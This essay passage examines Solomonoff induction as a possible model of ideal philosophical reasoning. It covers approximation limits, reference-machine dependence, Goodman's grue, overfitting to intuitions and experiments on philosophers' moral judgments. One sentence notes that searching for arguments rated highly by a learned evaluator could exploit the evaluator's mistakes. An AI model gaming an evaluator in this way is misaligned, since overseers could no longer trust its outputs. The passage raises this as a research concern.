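So nobody can rely on both replies. People who use approximations lose the guarantee that their predictions will converge, because it holds only for the ideal, which cannot be computed.

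The disagreement can last no matter how much data arrives. Suppose that one approximation keeps only the hypotheses "fair coin" and "all ones", and another keeps only "fair coin" and "alternating". On the data 101010…, the first gives every bit after the first 0 a 50% chance of being 1, while the second becomes almost certain of each next bit. Serious approximations would keep far more hypotheses, but each must leave some out, and they may leave out different ones.

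People could agree to use only approximations that exclude the same sequences. But they would then be assuming that those sequences will not occur, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. A defender might instead say that the uncomputable prior represents their real beliefs and that the approximation is just a tool for estimating them. It is hard to see what would make this true, because a computable prior would explain equally well everything the defender ever said or did.

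If there were an ideal method of philosophy, two schools might both approximate it in good faith and still disagree forever. Their disagreement would not prove that either had reasoned incorrectly, since they might have left out different possibilities.

### How complex a powerful predictor has to be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no computable method is almost as simple and general as Solomonoff's, by a demanding standard of generality in which a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually predicts every further bit correctly. Putnam's construction produces a sequence by running a predictor and always choosing the opposite of the bit it predicts. Describing this sequence takes only the predictor's own description and a short instruction, so every computable predictor fails on a sequence whose description is at most slightly longer than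 its own. A predictor that learns all sequences with descriptions of up to n bits must therefore have a description of roughly n bits or more.

Such predictors exist and need only slightly more than n bits. One of them stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have printed past the current position, then uses the output of one that agrees with the data so far as its prediction. For n = 100, the stored number takes about 115 bits.

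The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds. Legg also proved that one short program learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute for all large enough n. After n bits of data, this program runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts using the first that agrees with the data. Complex predictors are therefore necessary only for sequences that take an extremely long time to generate. But the short program is too slow to use, since it could need more than 10^60 steps after only 100 bits of data. Legg points out that the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes running time, so no predictor can be short, fast and extremely general.

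A second theorem limits what people can prove about powerful predictors. For any consistent formal system, there is a number m such that, when n is greater than m, nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of up to n bits. Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine. To see why the limit exists, suppose there were such a proof for a large n. A program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first such proof, and print the predictor it is about. The program contains only the rules of the system and the number n, so it is much shorter than n bits and gives a short description of the predictor. This contradicts the first theorem, by which such a predictor has no short description. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

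Philosophy might likewise have a short definition of ideal reasoning, while every usable method of great generality is long and too complicated for anyone to prove that it works. How much this would matter in practice depends on whether philosophical questions resemble the sequences that take a great deal of computation to generate, and nobody knows whether they do.

### Training networks on random computations

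Researchers have tried to approximate Solomonoff induction by training neural networks on the output of random programs. If training succeeds perfectly, a network that minimizes its log loss on data from many sources makes the same predictions as the mixture of those sources. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. Each program gets 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells, and can print at most 256 symbols.

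Larger networks predicted the output better. Nobody can calculate the ideal's loss on such data, so the researchers used the programs that generated the data to calculate an upper limit on it. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but the limit was loose, so they may still have been far from the ideal. The researchers also trained networks on a simpler kind of source, for which the best mixture is computable. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and the largest one matched the best possible predictions on these sources. Transformers fell short of the best possible predictions on sequences four times as long as those in training.

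*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) used random neural networks in place of random programs. The networks were LSTMs, an older type that processes a sequence one symbol at a time. An LSTM with random weights turns random characters into text with some structure, for example by repeating certain characters more than others. Bloem kept a store of sequences and repeatedly passed some of them through newly generated LSTMs, so that more structure built up. Bloem then trained a transformer on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long, and no real text.

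Bloem tested the transformer on Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of computer code. Giving all 256 possible characters the same probability would result in a loss of 8 bits per character, and the transformer did substantially better. It also clearly beat a Markov model that Bloem fitted to the same stretch of text, which predicts each character from at most the five before it. Larger transformers did better still. With further training on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, the transformer reached its final performance about a million sequences sooner than one trained from scratch, not counting the 20 million random sequences. The final performance of the two was similar.

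The transformer did worse than the Markov model on most of the artificial tests. It did not solve one that repeatedly gives six random bits followed by the same six in reverse, even though half the bits are completely predictable. Bloem admits that "universal" is a slight overstatement. The theory also has a gap. Data that have passed through n + 2 random networks come from a distribution that dominates the output of a universal machine after n steps. But the guaranteed fraction of the probability shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the proof does not establish dominance over everything the machine could print without a time limit.

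Bloem also used the universal machine of Grau-Moya and colleagues to generate training data. He suggests that the LSTMs may have worked better because graphics processors run them faster, or because they naturally favour patterns that resemble real text. Solomonoff's definition provides no guidance on either point. This supports Sterkenburg's argument that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to think hard about the assumptions built into their methods. Still, the idea of training on random computations, which have no obvious connection with Wikipedia, came from the theory, so an ideal can lead to good ideas even if it is a poor measure of progress.

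### Philosophy without a stopping signal

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares philosophy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* defines this as a machine that can edit its earlier output and can run forever. It solves a problem if it changes each part of its output only finitely often and the final version is correct. Its answers are therefore limit-computable, and nobody watching it can tell whether the current answer is the last. Dai sees a similar pattern in philosophy, where people keep changing their minds as new arguments appear.

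A commenter on the essay gave knowledge as an example, writing that philosophers had a settled theory for 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, and then Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. In a standard case, someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. That person has a justified true belief about the time, but most people would hesitate to call it knowledge.

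Dai also compares philosophy to a debate with no fixed number of rounds. In mathematics, a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after another round or two to find and fix mistakes. Another commenter traces the difference to the steps in the argument. Each step of a proof follows accepted rules, so anyone can check it quickly. Philosophers use steps that nobody has reduced to rules, so an objection that no one has thought of yet could undermine any of them, and a further objection could undermine that objection.

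These two comparisons do not quite agree. A General Turing Machine can settle any question about whether some number has a property that a program can check, by answering "no" until it finds one. But it cannot settle every question about whether there is a number a such that every number b stands in a given checkable relation to it. Further alternations between "there is" and "every" lead to still harder questions. Such alternations resemble a debate in which one side offers an argument and the other may raise any objection. If philosophical debates have no limit on the number of rounds or the length of the arguments, philosophy may be too hard even for a General Turing Machine, in which case the discussion might never settle.

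Defining good philosophical answers as those on which some process of argument would finally settle gives nobody a reason to believe any particular answer today. One could replace the first thousand years of the process's output with random answers without changing the answers on which it finally settles. A limit on the number of revisions would help. For example, a program that guesses whether another program stops needs to change its guess at most once, so if it does change its guess, the new answer is known to be final. Nobody has found such a limit for philosophical questions.

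People often have to act before a debate ends, so they need some way of deciding when to stop debating. Sterkenburg describes a similar problem for users of Solomonoff's predictor, who must decide when an estimate is good enough. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could, the predictor is not within practical reach.

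A philosopher who stops early is in much the same position. They can say that their answer has survived the objections raised so far, but they cannot claim that it is ideal, or even that they know how far it is from the ideal answer. If they use a finite mixture of computable methods and know the right answers to past questions, they can also say that they have done nearly as well as the best of those methods.

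One commenter on Dai's essay hoped that people could get stronger evidence by building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they kept agreeing with one another and with careful human reasoning. Dai replied that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test because nobody yet knew they existed. The rare opening string in Li and Teng's example shows how this could happen, since two methods can agree almost everywhere and still give completely different answers in an unusual case.

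A limit-computable ideal can still guide how people treat the process of argument. Dai considers what someone would do if a General Turing Machine were their only way to solve important problems. They would try to learn how it worked and copy it. If they couldn't, they would surround it with layers of protection to keep it running. Training another system to imitate its visible behaviour would be risky, because the machine might have hidden internal states and nobody could check that the imitation would settle on the same answers. Dai writes that the same reasoning, applied to philosophy, leads to familiar proposals such as stopping technological progress through global coordination, or having AIs take their ultimate goals from simulated humans in a safe virtual environment.

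## The choice of reference machine

Even someone who could run Solomonoff induction would first have to choose a reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Defenders of the theory point out that this choice changes description lengths only by a constant, which is usually negligible with long streams of data. But philosophy has very little data, so the size of the constant matters.

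### The invariance theorem

*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) gives Solomonoff's definition, in which a universal machine U, after reading a suitable string t, processes the rest of its input exactly as another machine V would. The string t is a translator, like the software that lets a laptop run games written for an old console.

Suppose U and V are both universal, and let p be the shortest program that makes V print a string s. Then t followed by p makes U print s, so the shortest program for s on U can't be longer than t and p together:

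K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + length of t.

V also has a translator t′ for U, so the same argument gives K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + length of t′. Neither translator depends on s, so the two measures of complexity differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string, a result called the invariance theorem.

The length of the translator also limits regret. If t is 100 bits long, the predictor based on U never falls more than 100 bits behind the one based on V, whatever the data. Specialists therefore tend to regard the choice of machine as "usually irrelevant", since most of their results hold only up to a constant.

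### What the theorem leaves open

The constant depends on the two machines being compared. Sterkenburg points out that if we start with a particular sequence and choose the machines afterwards, the sequence's complexity on one machine can differ from that on the other by any amount.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example of a machine with a string built in. Let s be the results of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine given random input produces s with a probability of about 1 in 2^1,000,000. A rigged machine prints s if its input begins with 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. The rigged machine is still universal, because adding a 1 to the front of any program for the ordinary machine translates it into a program for the rigged one. But given random input, it prints s at least half the time.

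The same trick works for any hypothesis. For example, s could be a program for the theory that an act is wrong if and only if someone does it on a Tuesday. This theory would then have a one-bit description and about half of the starting weight, while every other description would grow by at most one bit. The regret bounds give little reason to reject this machine, since its bound against any other hypothesis is at most one bit worse than before.

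A few verdicts on actual cases would refute the Tuesday theory, but one could just as easily build in a theory that fits every verdict so far and gives an absurd one on the next case. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They add that the predictions become independent of the machine as the data grow.

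That is almost right. Sterkenburg reports that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge. This is compatible with a fixed limit on regret. Suppose one predictor gives the correct bit 60% and the other gives it 50%, and at the next step they swap places, and so on for ever. Neither ever leads by more than about 0.26 bits, but they never agree. If a computable source generates the data, the probability of getting such a sequence is zero, so this exception matters less than the trouble with short data. (People who use computable approximations lose even this assurance, as Neth's dilemma shows.)

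### Thirty verdicts against a hundred bits

Suppose theories A and B give rival answers to a philosophical question. If A's description is 10 bits shorter, the universal prior favours A by 2^10, or about a thousand to one. A change of language can lengthen A's description by up to the length of one translator and shorten B's by up to the length of the other, so the prior odds can shift by a factor of 2 to the power of the two lengths combined. If the translators total 100 bits, about what a computer uses to store twelve characters of plain text, that factor is 2^100, or about 10^30. Li and Teng derive a matching limit of 4^c on the change in a single hypothesis's weight, where c is the constant in the invariance theorem, and warn that c may be large.

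Now suppose the evidence consists of thirty yes-or-no verdicts on test cases. If A predicts all of them with certainty, it gives them a probability of 1. A rival that treats each verdict as a coin flip gives them a probability of 1/2^30. The evidence then favours A by 30 bits, or about a billion to one, which is the most any theory could gain over this rival. But if the choice of language had put A 100 bits behind, A would still be 70 bits behind, with odds of about 10^21 to one against it.

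Real evidence would be weaker. If verdicts are right 90% of the time and A matches 27 of the thirty, its advantage over the coin-flipper is only about 16 bits.

A rival theory that gives definite wrong answers can lose more bits than one that assigns even odds. If verdicts are 90% reliable, a correct theory gains on average about 2.5 bits over such a rival for each case on which the two differ, so about forty of these cases would make up 100 bits. But people usually disagree about the cases on which serious theories differ. If verdicts on contested cases are right only 60% of the time, the average gain is about 0.12 bits, and making up 100 bits would take about 850 cases.

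In weather forecasting, by contrast, a method that gains only a hundredth of a bit per observation makes up 100 bits in 10,000 observations. A weather station that records the temperature hourly collects that many in about fourteen months.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest turning short sequences into long ones by putting everything already known, perhaps all of science, in front of the data. This would help less in philosophy, because two moral theories may be equally compatible with all of physics and biology, and the added data would then favour neither. The extra text would mostly supply vocabulary. If it contained a good definition of pain, a theory about pain could refer to that definition in a few bits. Theories would then count as simple if they suited the concepts that earlier writers happened to use.

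### Agents that never escape a bad prior

A bad choice of machine does more damage to an agent that acts on its predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly it can affect the ideal agent AIXI. They take an arbitrary rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that looks ordinary while the agent obeys the rule but gives it zero reward for ever once it disobeys. Some universal machine gives this environment a very large starting weight.

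Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the punishing environment starts with 100 times as much weight as the ordinary mixture. While the agent obeys, both make the same predictions, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1. Disobeying therefore has an expected reward of at most about 0.0099. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from obeying, it obeys, and it never learns that disobeying would have gone unpunished.

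This can happen even in a simple guessing game. If the rule gets only every third bit right, an agent with this prior follows the rule and does worse than someone who guesses at random. The agent may learn to predict perfectly what it sees, but it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and Hutter also show that a common measure of an agent's intelligence depends so heavily on the machine that, on some machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

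One remedy is to make the agent explore more. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually does well on average whatever the reference machine, but it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

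Philosophers, like AIXI, choose what to explore. A school that is nearly certain a line of argument is worthless will not pursue it, and so will not find out if it is wrong. But reading an unpopular argument rarely takes more than an afternoon, so exploration is a better remedy for philosophers than for AIXI.

### The search for a natural machine

The obvious response to all these examples is to exclude contrived machines, but that requires a definition of "contrived". Müller noticed that in the coin-toss example, the rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps natural machines are the ones that other machines can easily imitate.

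To make this precise, Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine one at a time. Once a machine has read a bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so the process moves at random from machine to machine. If it visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, these frequencies could serve as natural weights, and rigged machines would get very little weight.

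Müller proved that no such frequencies exist. The proof constructs an infinite chain of universal machines, which Müller compares to a computer virus. The first machine turns into an ordinary machine if the next bit is 0 and into the second machine in the chain otherwise. The second turns into the ordinary machine only if the next two bits are both 0, the third only if the next three are, and so on. The chance of leaving the chain shrinks at each step, so a process that starts at the first machine has about a 29% chance of never leaving.

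Some smaller collections of machines do have stable frequencies, but Müller found that none of them is uniquely natural, because relabelling the outputs of every machine in a collection gives another that works equally well. For example, one can describe the gas in a box by listing the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round, and a state that is simple in one format may be less simple in the other. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because of this ambiguity, but the theorems cover only Müller's own construction and close relatives, so they do not prove this wider conclusion. Anyone who disagrees still has to explain why one way of labelling the world is better than another, which is already a philosophical question.

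A less ambitious idea is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their results suggest that the test is also too weak. In the example with odds of 100 to 1, the bad machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the good one. If the rule of behaviour is simple, the translator in the other direction is little longer than a description of the good machine.

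*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because it stands out. They could still write programs in their favourite languages using translators. This convention would let researchers compare their numbers, but it would not make the shorter theory more likely to be true. It would also be harder to agree on a machine in philosophy, where the choice could decide which theory wins.

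*Realism about the external world* (2026) proposes solving the problem by counting as the theory's predictions only those that hold for every universal machine. This makes good sense for long-run results. After thirty verdicts, however, some machine predicts "yes" for the next case and another predicts "no", so the theory would make no prediction about it.

### Simplicity as a subjective prior

Dai has asked what it means that nobody can define complexity without a free parameter, and whether this shows that complexity is subjective. A common reply is that the parameter only adds a constant, so calling complexity subjective is like calling the speed of a sorting method subjective because it depends on the programming language. The comparison is fair for long inputs, which are the ones used to judge sorting methods. But the constant can matter for short inputs, and although it is finite for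 any two languages, there is no limit to how large it can be across all pairs.

Sterkenburg's account supports a more subjective reading. Every universal machine corresponds to some set of weights for the mixture, so choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a prior, with the assumptions that involves. The regret bounds still hold, but we can no longer claim that the theory identifies which hypotheses really are simple.

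Scientists can accept a prior that depends on the choice of reference machine, because their data will eventually outweigh most reasonable choices. But in philosophy, a theory of ideal reasoning that didn't specify the prior would leave much of what philosophers argue about unsettled.

### "Person", "experience" and "grue"

Imagine two languages for ethics. In the first, "person" is a primitive term, which needs no definition, and defining "experience" takes 40 bits. In the second, "experience" is primitive and defining "person" takes 60 bits. Suppose that "never kill a person" takes 20 bits in the first language and "minimize painful experience" takes 20 bits in the second.

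| | "Person" is primitive | "Experience" is primitive |
|---|---|---|
| Never kill a person | 20 bits | 80 bits |
| Minimize painful experience | 60 bits | 20 bits |

In the first language, the rule about persons is 40 bits shorter than the rule about experience, and in the second it is 60 bits longer. Switching languages therefore shifts the odds between them by a factor of 2^100. These numbers are invented, and real definitions would probably be much longer, if anyone could give them at all.

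Philosophers disagree about which of these languages is better. Some hold that a person is just a body and a series of connected experiences, which makes "experience" the more basic term. Others reply that every experience belongs to someone, so we can't explain what an experience is without mentioning the subject who has it. A simplicity prior can't settle this dispute, because writing one down requires taking a side.

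The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1955 with the invented word "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after 2100 will be blue.

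"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". A thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is bleen and nobody does. "All emeralds are green" is therefore a shorter theory than "all emeralds are grue" in English, but a longer one in the other language. Each language corresponds to a universal machine, and all of Solomonoff's guarantees hold for both machines.

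The mistake about emeralds does limited damage, because the wrong theory will start to make false predictions when people look at a new emerald in 2100. In ethics, there may be no date when such a mistake starts to show. Suppose a word means "harm" in every case anyone has discussed and "benefit" in all others. The principle "avoid whatever this word names" then fits existing verdicts exactly as well as "avoid harm" does.

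Goodman's own solution helps explain why nobody is tempted by that principle. He thought people should prefer entrenched terms, which are terms that people have often used in successful generalizations. This excludes "grue" and the strange word for harm, and it suggests that the languages philosophers seriously consider are far less varied than the universal machines. But "person" and "experience" are both well entrenched, so the rule doesn't decide between them. The rule also counts against useful new concepts, as the modern concept of probability would have been in 1500.

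### A mixture over languages

Someone who can't choose between languages might use a mixture of them. If the two languages for ethics get half the weight each, both rules have an effective length of 21 bits and start with equal odds, so thirty verdicts could make a real difference. With a thousand equally weighted languages, a theory's effective length would be at most about 10 bits more than its length in the language that suits it best. This is a good solution for people who agree on a list of reasonable languages.

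Using a mixture over languages does not, in general, remove the problem of choosing a reference machine. There are infinitely many languages, so they can't all have equal weight, and someone has to decide which get more. A speaker of the "grue" language could give most of the weight to languages like their own. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that mixtures over all universal machines give exactly the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. A mixture over languages is therefore equivalent to a single reference machine, and choosing the weights amounts to choosing that machine.

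How much the choice of reference machine matters depends on what people disagree about. If someone replaces the language of experience with ten slight variants and gives each the same weight as the language of persons, the odds shift against the rule about persons by a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits. A handful of reliable verdicts could reverse that shift. Leaving out the language of persons would penalize the rule by about 60 bits, and thirty verdicts could not offset that against a rival that treats each verdict as a coin flip.

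## What could take the place of observations

Solomonoff's predictor can't learn the answer to a question such as whether knowledge is justified true belief, because both sides of the dispute expect the same observations. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a blog post from April 2026, suggested that if anything is distinctive about philosophy, it is "the ease of getting stuck in wrong answers", since the world often provides no evidence that an answer is wrong.

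A theory of philosophical reasoning needs something other than observations to score predictions against. The main candidates are people's intuitions, the written record of philosophical argument, the conclusions people would reach after very long reflection, and practical success.

### A Gettier case as a data point

If intuitions are the data, as zhukeepa proposed, Gettier's counterexamples are among the best-known observations in philosophy. When someone reads a stopped clock that happens to be right, most philosophers judge that the person doesn't know the time. Under theory J, knowledge is justified true belief. Theory N adds that the belief must not rest on a falsehood. J predicts the verdict "knows", but N predicts "doesn't know" because the person falsely assumed that the clock was working.

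Suppose intuitions agree with the correct theory 90% of the time. Then J gave the actual verdict a probability of 10% and lost 3.3 bits, while N gave it 90% and lost 0.15 bits. The case favours N by about 3.2 bits, or nine to one. If N's extra condition takes 20 bits to state, N needs seven such cases to overtake J. Ordinary cases of knowledge don't help N, because the two theories agree about them.

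Philosophers can easily invent seven variants of the stopped clock, but these may not be seven separate pieces of evidence. If one mental shortcut produces all the verdicts, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong about the whole family, then the complete set of verdicts has a probability of 10% under J and 90% under N, however many there are. N's advantage from the verdicts stays at 3.2 bits, and J remains well ahead overall.

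### Overfitting

In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, worries about errors of this kind. Overfitting happens when someone makes a theory so flexible that it fits the errors in the data as well as the pattern. A curve with ten adjustable parameters can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements and then miss the eleventh badly. Williamson argues that philosophers overfit when they complicate their theories to fit people's verdicts about cases, because those verdicts often come from heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes give wrong answers.

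Theories of knowledge offer many opportunities to add conditions in response to counterexamples. In one example, a driver looks at the only real barn in an area where a film crew has put up many fake barn fronts. Her belief that she sees a barn is justified and true, and doesn't obviously rest on a falsehood, yet many philosophers deny that she knows. One can add a condition to N that excludes this case, and another when the next counterexample appears.

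The universal prior provides some protection against conditions added to fit a single case. If a condition written for the barn case alone adds 15 bits to a theory and saves only 3.2, the shorter theory, which treats the verdict as an error, remains more probable. Adding the condition would make the theory more probable only if intuitions were right more than 99.997% of the time. By this standard, philosophers who give up a simple theory because of one counterexample are treating their intuitions as about that reliable.

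This protection works against scattered errors, but heuristics produce systematic ones. Suppose a heuristic gives the wrong verdict in thirty cases that share some feature. A 15-bit condition that mentions the feature saves about 95 bits, so the mixture gives more weight to the theory that includes it. That theory predicts people's judgements better but is a worse account of knowledge. To avoid this mistake, someone would have to specify which errors to expect, and so would need to know which verdicts are wrong.

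*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) reports that Akira Inoue and colleagues have tried a standard statistical remedy for overfitting in political philosophy. They asked members of the public to judge thought experiments about fair distribution, then compared theories by the Akaike information criterion, which scores a theory on its fit and subtracts a fixed amount for each adjustable parameter. An extra parameter has to make the data at least 2.7 times as probable to be worth including. Verdicts that the winning theory doesn't fit may be errors or come from badly chosen thought experiments. On their data, a refined version of the view that everyone should have enough did not score better than the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. The criterion needs no reference machine, but the researchers had to choose the competing theories themselves. It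 also can't be used to distinguish a correct principle from a bias that most of the public shares.

Whether this matters depends on what philosophy is about. According to the 2026 blog post, Williamson regards philosophy as a science whose methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. Someone who studies knowledge is interested in knowledge itself, much as an ornithologist is interested in birds and not in the word "bird". Intuitions would then resemble readings from an instrument, and philosophers should find out when the instrument fails. One commenter doubted the comparison with birds, because parthood, another of Williamson's examples, seemed much harder to separate from people's concept of it. The doubt seems reasonable, because people can catch a bird to check a report about it, but they usually check an intuition about knowledge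 against other intuitions.

Williamson's advice offers a partial way round this. As *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025) summarizes it, philosophers should build formal models that make many testable predictions and accept constraints from other disciplines. A theory of knowledge that conflicts with a successful theory in another field has failed a test that doesn't depend on intuitions about clocks and barns. According to the blog post, however, Dai, who considers philosophy's methods far less well understood than those of science, is more likely to be right.

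### How stable philosophers' intuitions are

Several experiments suggest that expertise does little to remove the noise. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas changed the verdicts of professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects, looking for conditions under which the effect would shrink.

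Every participant rated how good or bad it would be to save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it onto a sidetrack, where it would kill one person. They also rated either pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or dropping someone into its path through a trapdoor. Among those who read about the hiker, 24% rated pushing and switching the same if they saw the switch case first, compared with 45% if they saw it second. These figures combine philosophers and non-philosophers, and the researchers found no sign that order affected philosophers less. Among 99 professors specializing in ethics, who saw either the hiker or the trapdoor, the share giving equal ratings was 26% when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. The sample is too small to show that specialists do worse than other philosophers, but the results don't suggest that they do better.

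Half the participants were told to reflect carefully and consider other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others. Reflection changed their verdicts (39% rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others) but did not reduce the effect of order.

Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described outcomes of this kind as deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. Some of this difference might be reasonable if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that explanation, because the choices moved towards an even split when participants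 saw a second scenario with the opposite wording.

The most important later test, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021), tried five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and lay people. With all five scenarios combined, framing changed the verdicts of both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When the scenarios were considered separately, framing clearly affected philosophers only in the choice between a gamble and a certain outcome. Lay people were also more willing to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. Philosophers showed no significant effect there, which could be a real advantage. But Wiegmann acknowledged that the lay people's result would not stay significant after a correction for the number of tests.

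Other order effects have held up less well. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015, order made no real difference to whether philosophers endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. 59% of those who had read the switch case first endorsed it, compared with 62% of those who had read it second. Large replications with lay people also mostly failed to find an order effect that earlier studies had reported for a thought experiment about knowledge. So the boxcar results don't show that all philosophical intuitions are equally unstable.

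A mixture could easily learn the effect of order and predict both the 24% and the 45%, but nothing in the data indicates which order produces the better verdicts. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that the problem may be a conflict between stable intuitions rather than instability. Its author has the intuition that the safe option is right under one wording, that the gamble is right under the other, and that the wording can't make a difference. All three intuitions can persist, as a visual illusion does, even though they can't all be true. In that case, repeating the measurement would only confirm the contradiction.

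One could instead discard the doubtful data. Folke Tersman, whose work Brun and colleagues describe, argues that people shouldn't rely on a moral judgment that their intellectual equals reject. That removes some of the noise, but Tersman admits that with fewer judgments, several theories are more likely to tie.

### The record of arguments

Philosophers' writing forms one long sequence of symbols. If the next word of the literature counts as the observation, Solomonoff's theory applies unchanged. It guarantees good predictions of what philosophers will write, whether or not what they write is true. A predictor trained on everything published before Gettier's 1963 paper would probably have given a high probability to the claim that knowledge is justified true belief, and its predictions up to that point would have suffered very little as a result.

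Log loss also does not weight ideas by their importance. Gettier's paper is only three pages long, so a predictor that failed to anticipate its central idea but adapted quickly might incur a few dozen extra bits of loss, a tiny share of its total loss on the exact words of a year's journals. A predictor could therefore have low loss on the literature and still miss most of the ideas that changed it.

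Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* helps explain what else such a predictor might miss. It sketches a philosopher who proposes ideas, evaluates existing ones and updates a hidden state that affects both activities.

Evaluation looks like the easiest part to learn, since the literature is full of examples. One could train a program to imitate philosophers' evaluations and then search for the arguments it rates most highly, though the search could find arguments that exploit the program's mistakes. Dai thinks this approach might turn out well but sees no basis for confidence that leaving out the other two parts would be safe, especially in the long run.

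Dai doubts that a program could learn to propose ideas because there are too few examples to learn from. There are many discussions of Gettier's cases, but few ideas as new as the cases were. Published work also leaves out most of the ideas that philosophers considered and dropped, so it gives a distorted picture of how they search for ideas.

The hidden state is difficult because nobody can observe it. Two philosophers might defend the same views in print for twenty years while one of them slowly loses faith in verdicts about strange cases. A reader couldn't tell them apart until a new case appeared and they responded differently. In principle, Solomonoff's mixture can handle this because its programs can have hidden states of their own, and it would learn to predict both philosophers from enough text. But cases that reveal such a difference are rare, and a practical system has only the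 text that exists.

Confusion may be part of the hidden state. Dai notes that people sometimes notice when a question lies outside their experience, and feel confused instead of confidently applying what they know. A commenter proposed a Bayesian counterpart, in which a drop in certainty is a signal to explore. For example, someone who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times is nearly certain about the coin, and a single tail makes them less certain. This describes surprise at an observation well, but a person can begin to wonder whether insects deserve moral concern without having seen an insect do anything unexpected.

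### The verdict of a long reflection

A more ambitious target is what people would conclude if they had as much time as they needed. Some writers hope for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would work through the hardest questions before doing anything irreversible. In the comments on the same essay, Dai imagined a group of the best AI researchers, philosophers and others working in a safe and productive environment, with good rules for dealing with one another, no deadline, and the option of handing questions to other reasoning processes. A commenter doubted that anyone knows how to specify a process that people could trust completely to reach the right answers. Dai admitted not having the details but did not think they would be hugely difficult to find.

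The group's final verdicts would be a much better target than the current literature, because they would take account of arguments that nobody has thought of yet. But they would arrive too late to be useful for training. If the group announces all its answers at once after a thousand years, the mixture keeps its starting weights until then, and by that time the group has already answered the questions people wanted the mixture to answer.

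One could train on shorter reflections and extrapolate, for example by comparing what people think after an hour, a month and a year. This assumes that later changes in opinion resemble earlier ones. Success on questions that people settle within a year would also be weak evidence that the method works on questions that stay open for centuries.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment gives a small reason for caution, because reflection changed people's verdicts without making them less dependent on the order of presentation. A minute's thought is weak evidence about a thousand years of it, but if the effect persisted, two groups that read the same arguments in different orders could reach different conclusions. There would then be no single "verdict of long reflection", and someone would have to choose between the groups.

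### Practical success

The commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* who found the concept of metaphilosophy too broad also argued that philosophers should seek feedback from the world. The commenter wrote that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that good philosophy should make those who have it stronger. The commenter expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation.

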